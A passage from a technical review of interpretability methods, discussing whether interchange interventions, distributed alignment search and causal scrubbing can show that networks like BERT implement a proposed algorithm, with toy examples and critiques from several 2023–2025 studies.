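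Most of these tests don't involve a broader and a narrower word, so they can't show whether newer models store a relation or just the words. Doan and colleagues come closest, because they performed swaps inside current models during NLI. But they deliberately left monotonicity out of their hypothesis and varied only the negation, so their experiments have no counterpart to lexrel.

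## Does high agreement show that a network runs the algorithm?

In BERT, even a perfect score was compatible with two accounts of what the network stored. Some critics go further and doubt that a perfect score shows a network runs the proposed algorithm at all. Geiger and his co-authors argue on philosophical grounds that it does, or very nearly does.

### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

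Philosophers have long asked when a physical system counts as carrying out a computation. In 1967 Hilary Putnam required only that the system's states can be mapped to the computation's states so that their steps match. Putnam and John Searle later objected that if any mapping is allowed, almost any object carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also affect one another as the parts of the computation do.

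*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, makes this requirement precise. A system carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, if necessary after we rewrite the system's state in new coordinates. They first present this as a minimum requirement, but later lean towards treating it as sufficient. If an alignment passes every swap, we can use it to work out what would have happened if any variable had been different, and how to make it happen. An explanation needs little more than that on the account of causal explanation they adopt. The 2021 study used the same standard, defining success as agreement after every matched swap.

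One of the studies' own examples does not fit this view well. It is a small circuit that compares two pairs of objects and has two internal values. The first records whether the first pair matches. The second is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step and then copies to its output. The circuit never checks the second pair separately and never uses the first value.

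We can still describe the circuit in coordinates that fit the obvious algorithm, because the answer and whether the first pair matches together determine whether the second pair matches. Suppose the base's first pair matches and its second doesn't, so the answer is false. We replace the first relation with "different" from a source. The algorithm now has two mismatched pairs and returns true. To make the same change in the circuit, we work out the second relation from the two internal values, compare it with the new first relation, and write the result, "true", into the circuit's second value. The circuit copies this value to its output. Every other swap succeeds in the same way.

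Our change of coordinates performs the comparison, and the circuit only copies the result. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that one might feel strongly that this circuit doesn't implement the algorithm. A rotation, the kind of map that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns, couldn't have produced the agreement. A swap after a rotation adds part of the source's state to part of the base's, and the circuit can't determine from any such sum whether two relations are equal. The strength of high agreement as evidence therefore depends on how much the map can compute.

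### Untrained networks that pass

Geiger and colleagues checked for this problem in 2023. They applied DAS to untrained networks, which performed at chance on the equality task, and tried to make the networks' outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. With a small hidden layer, DAS couldn't raise the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose because DAS could use many more random connections.

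The group concluded that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This conclusion is fair for small networks, but the rise in large ones counts against it as a general rule. The main equality result is fairly safe because the trained networks had only 16 or 32 units per layer. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and the paper reports no similar control for it.

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with no limit on the map, agreement is available almost everywhere. Their theorem covers any algorithm that solves the network's task, under five conditions:

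- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as sentences do.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network answers ordinary inputs correctly.

Some invertible map then makes every swap succeed. Because no two inputs share a state, each state identifies its input, so the map can be built to make every swap produce a state that leads to the output the algorithm would give after the same swap. Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as extreme overfitting. It proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

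The experiments show that learned maps can be surprisingly powerful. The non-linear maps that removed the first layer's advantage on the equality task were reversible neural networks, which gave near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer. The most complex of them reached over 80% on an untrained network. An untrained network can score this well because every test includes a swap, which gives the map a chance to put the right answer into the state.

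A later experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on models with random weights.

A further test used sentences with names that were absent from the map's training data. The non-linear map failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. The first maps had apparently relied on particular names, even though the test sentences were new. Testing an alignment for BERT only on new MoNLI sentences would therefore be a weak safeguard. The alignment should also work for words that DAS never saw, just as the 2020 study required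 BERT to answer correctly for held-out words.

### How exposed are the early results?

The 2020 and 2021 studies largely avoid this objection because they replaced whole vectors. If we put the base and source vectors through any invertible map, however complicated, replace all of the base's new coordinates with the source's, and reverse the map, we get back the source vector exactly. The choice of map therefore can't create agreement. Sutter and colleagues say the early methods assume that variables line up with neurons, but swapping a whole vector doesn't require that assumption within that vector.

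Choosing the best location, or the examples whose swaps succeeded, can still make the algorithm appear to match the network better than it does, but neither choice lets the experimenter compute the answer and insert it.

The new experiments also give evidence about whether the equality network's first layer discards the objects. Searches for the first object's identity stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. But when Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through the network, no two produced the same hidden state, so the information needed to recover the objects seems to remain.

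The first layer seems to keep traces of the objects in a very compressed form. The closest inputs were about 0.085 apart, while the closest first-layer states were about 0.0006 apart. For inputs whose relations differed, the closest states were about 0.011 apart, roughly 20 times farther. A map could in principle tell the objects apart, and one trained on only 1,000 examples did so on those examples, with over 99% IIA. The 2023 phrase "entirely abstracted" therefore can't be taken literally.

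Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the theorem by comparing it with older arguments by Putnam and Searle. They point out that the proof also gives a method for controlling a network through concepts such as "same shape", which could be seen as good news. But they agree that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested cases. A map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help with such predictions. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

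This reply is sensible, but it means that agreement alone is not enough for a good explanation. The agreement has to hold for new kinds of input, under a map too simple to solve the task. Researchers can also measure how much the map contributes by training it on a control task and subtracting its score on that task, as the 2020 study did for probes. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues had already used such a control for swaps in 2024.

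### States that no input produces

Even with a simple map, a swap can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is almost unavoidable when a swap replaces only some of a vector's numbers. Suppose a network's natural states are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1). Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

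Comparisons of natural and altered states in real models showed that all three methods tested, including the version of DAS used on the language model Alpaca, moved states away from their natural distribution.

This is often harmless. If the later layers use only the sign of a quantity, an unusual size doesn't matter. The size of the differences in the hand-built equality network doesn't matter either.

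To show how it can do harm, Grant and colleagues built a network that sorts states (a, b, c, d) into classes A and B. It has three units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. The experimenter tries to turn a B state into an A state by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

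| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The answer changes as the experimenter hoped, but only because the experiment activates unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. The result therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises A. A partial swap can also activate unit 3. For example, putting the first number of (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0), for which unit 3 has the value 1.

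An altered state can also give the expected answer in the contexts researchers test and a wrong one in others. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones and repeating the swaps in different contexts. They also trained alignments with a penalty that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In artificial tasks, alignments whose altered states were closer to natural ones also tended to work better on classes absent from their training.

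It is less clear how often the problem matters in practice. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a non-trivial fraction of large effects are spurious. In their main text, Grant and colleagues show that states diverge and construct small networks in which divergence is misleading, but they don't measure that fraction.

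The library flags any altered state whose distance from the average exceeds 2, after adjusting for how much the numbers normally vary. Taken literally, this threshold is far too low for long vectors. An ordinary state with 768 numbers would typically be about 28 from the average by this measure, so the library would flag nearly everything. A better threshold would be based on how far natural states are from the average.

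The early BERT studies inserted whole vectors that BERT had produced for the source input, so the proof about partial swaps doesn't apply to them. The inserted vectors could still form a new combination with the base input's other vectors, so some swaps may have failed even where BERT handles word relations as the algorithm does.

Successful swaps are harder to dismiss. The early studies did not train their swaps to succeed, so swaps that worked by accident would have to produce the right label repeatedly by luck, though the clique search could select the lucky cases. DAS is more vulnerable to accidental success because it searches for any directions that give the predicted answer, including those that work only through unnatural states.

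### Directions that do nothing in ordinary use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes one way a network can show high agreement without running the algorithm. A learned direction can combine a part of the network's state that varies with the feature of interest but has no effect on the output, and another part that could affect the output but stays nearly constant on ordinary inputs. Swapping either part alone doesn't change the answer, but swapping along the combined direction can change it as predicted.

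A minimal example, constructed for this report, has two numbers, c and d, at the location under study. The number c is 1 when the answer should be "yes" and −1 when it should be "no", but no later step uses it. A third number, m, is elsewhere in the network and also equals 1 or −1. The output is m + 2d, and a positive output means "yes". On ordinary inputs d is always 0, so m alone determines the answer.

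The base is a "no" and the source a "yes". The combined direction weights c and d equally.

| What the swap replaces | c and d afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| c only | 1, 0 | −1 (no) |
| d only | −1, 0 | −1 (no) |
| Both numbers | 1, 0 | −1 (no) |
| The combined direction | 0, 1 | 1 (yes) |

The last swap moves the state equally along c and d. This pushes d to 1, a value it never has on ordinary inputs, and flips the answer. The reverse swap also flips the answer, so a search for a single direction at this location could reach 100% IIA. The third row shows that swapping the whole location avoids this misleading result, which is another advantage of the method used in 2020 and 2021.

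Makelov and colleagues argue that a vector with many dimensions is likely to contain suitable directions. They also show that the illusion extends to larger sets of directions, because one can add directions that hardly vary with the feature.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and others argued, according to Sutter and colleagues, that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating a method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that Wu and colleagues also argued that an alignment found by DAS still lets researchers predict and control the network. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the original critique.

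Méloux and colleagues think that stating an explanation's purpose resolves the dispute. A direction that reliably changes a network's answers may be good enough for someone who only wants to steer it. But the early studies were meant to find out how a network reaches its answers without intervention, and a dormant pathway is misleading for that purpose.

The 2023 BERT result is open to this doubt because other columns of the grid can still send information to the CLS column after layer 9. Swapping the entire CLS vector at that layer would be an easy check. If the swap had little effect, the apparent success of the learned directions would be suspicious. The equality network is less open to this doubt because its later layers receive information only through the 16 or 32 units of the first layer. Those units must encode the relations, or the objects needed to compute them, in some form, though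 a search could still pick the wrong directions.

### When several algorithms fit

A network can also pass every swap for more than one algorithm, as the adding network that copies its inputs does. Méloux and colleagues asked how common this is in trained networks. They used tasks small enough to search exhaustively, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and answers yes if either check succeeds.

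In one network with two hidden layers of three units, the researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. They then trained many networks on various logical operations and tested a fuller list of algorithms. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

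These counts exaggerate the conflict somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two locations as two incompatible explanations, but both can be true, because a network that computes a value in one layer and passes it to the next has that value in both layers. The finding that different algorithms fit the same network is more troubling.

The tasks are also unusually easy to fit. Apart from small random noise, there are only four possible inputs, which give 16 combinations of base and source for each variable. When the researchers trained one network on several logical operations at once, the number of perfect alignments fell, at least up to four operations. Fewer algorithms may therefore align with a network trained on a demanding task, though nobody can run the same exhaustive search on BERT. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are far from real language models,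 but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should demonstrate it.

They allow that a network may have more than one explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions, and two algorithms might be equally useful in the same way. If we want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

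The 22 alternatives in the MQNLI study were all closely related to the original variable, so the result doesn't rule out an algorithm that divides the computation quite differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends combining several kinds of evidence: swaps that restore a behaviour, removals that destroy it, a simpler replacement that preserves it, and success on new examples. The early BERT studies relied mainly on swaps.

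### What causal scrubbing would accept

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed on the Alignment Forum in 2022, also tests an explanation by moving states between inputs. The researcher replaces each state with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, and checks whether the network performs as well as before. If a neuron supposedly stores p, for example, its new value may come from any input with the same p. An interchange intervention can also bring in a different p, and the network's new answer should then match the algorithm's.

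Suppose a network stores p and q in separate neurons, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and outputs "true" if their sum is more than 0.5. It computes "p or q". If p and q are equal in all the data, its outputs are also correct for "p and q". Causal scrubbing would accept either explanation, because every replacement leaves both values unchanged. Interchange interventions would reject "p and q", because taking p from (true, true) and q from (false, false) makes the network output "true" when "p and q" is false.

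The stricter result comes from a combination that never occurs in the data, so someone who cares only about the network's ordinary behaviour could reasonably object to it. But causal scrubbing still creates some artificial states, and Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that do so on purpose. It also can't settle whether a network has computed a variable or only kept the values needed to compute it. Like interchange interventions, it would accept x + y as a variable in the adding network that copies its inputs.
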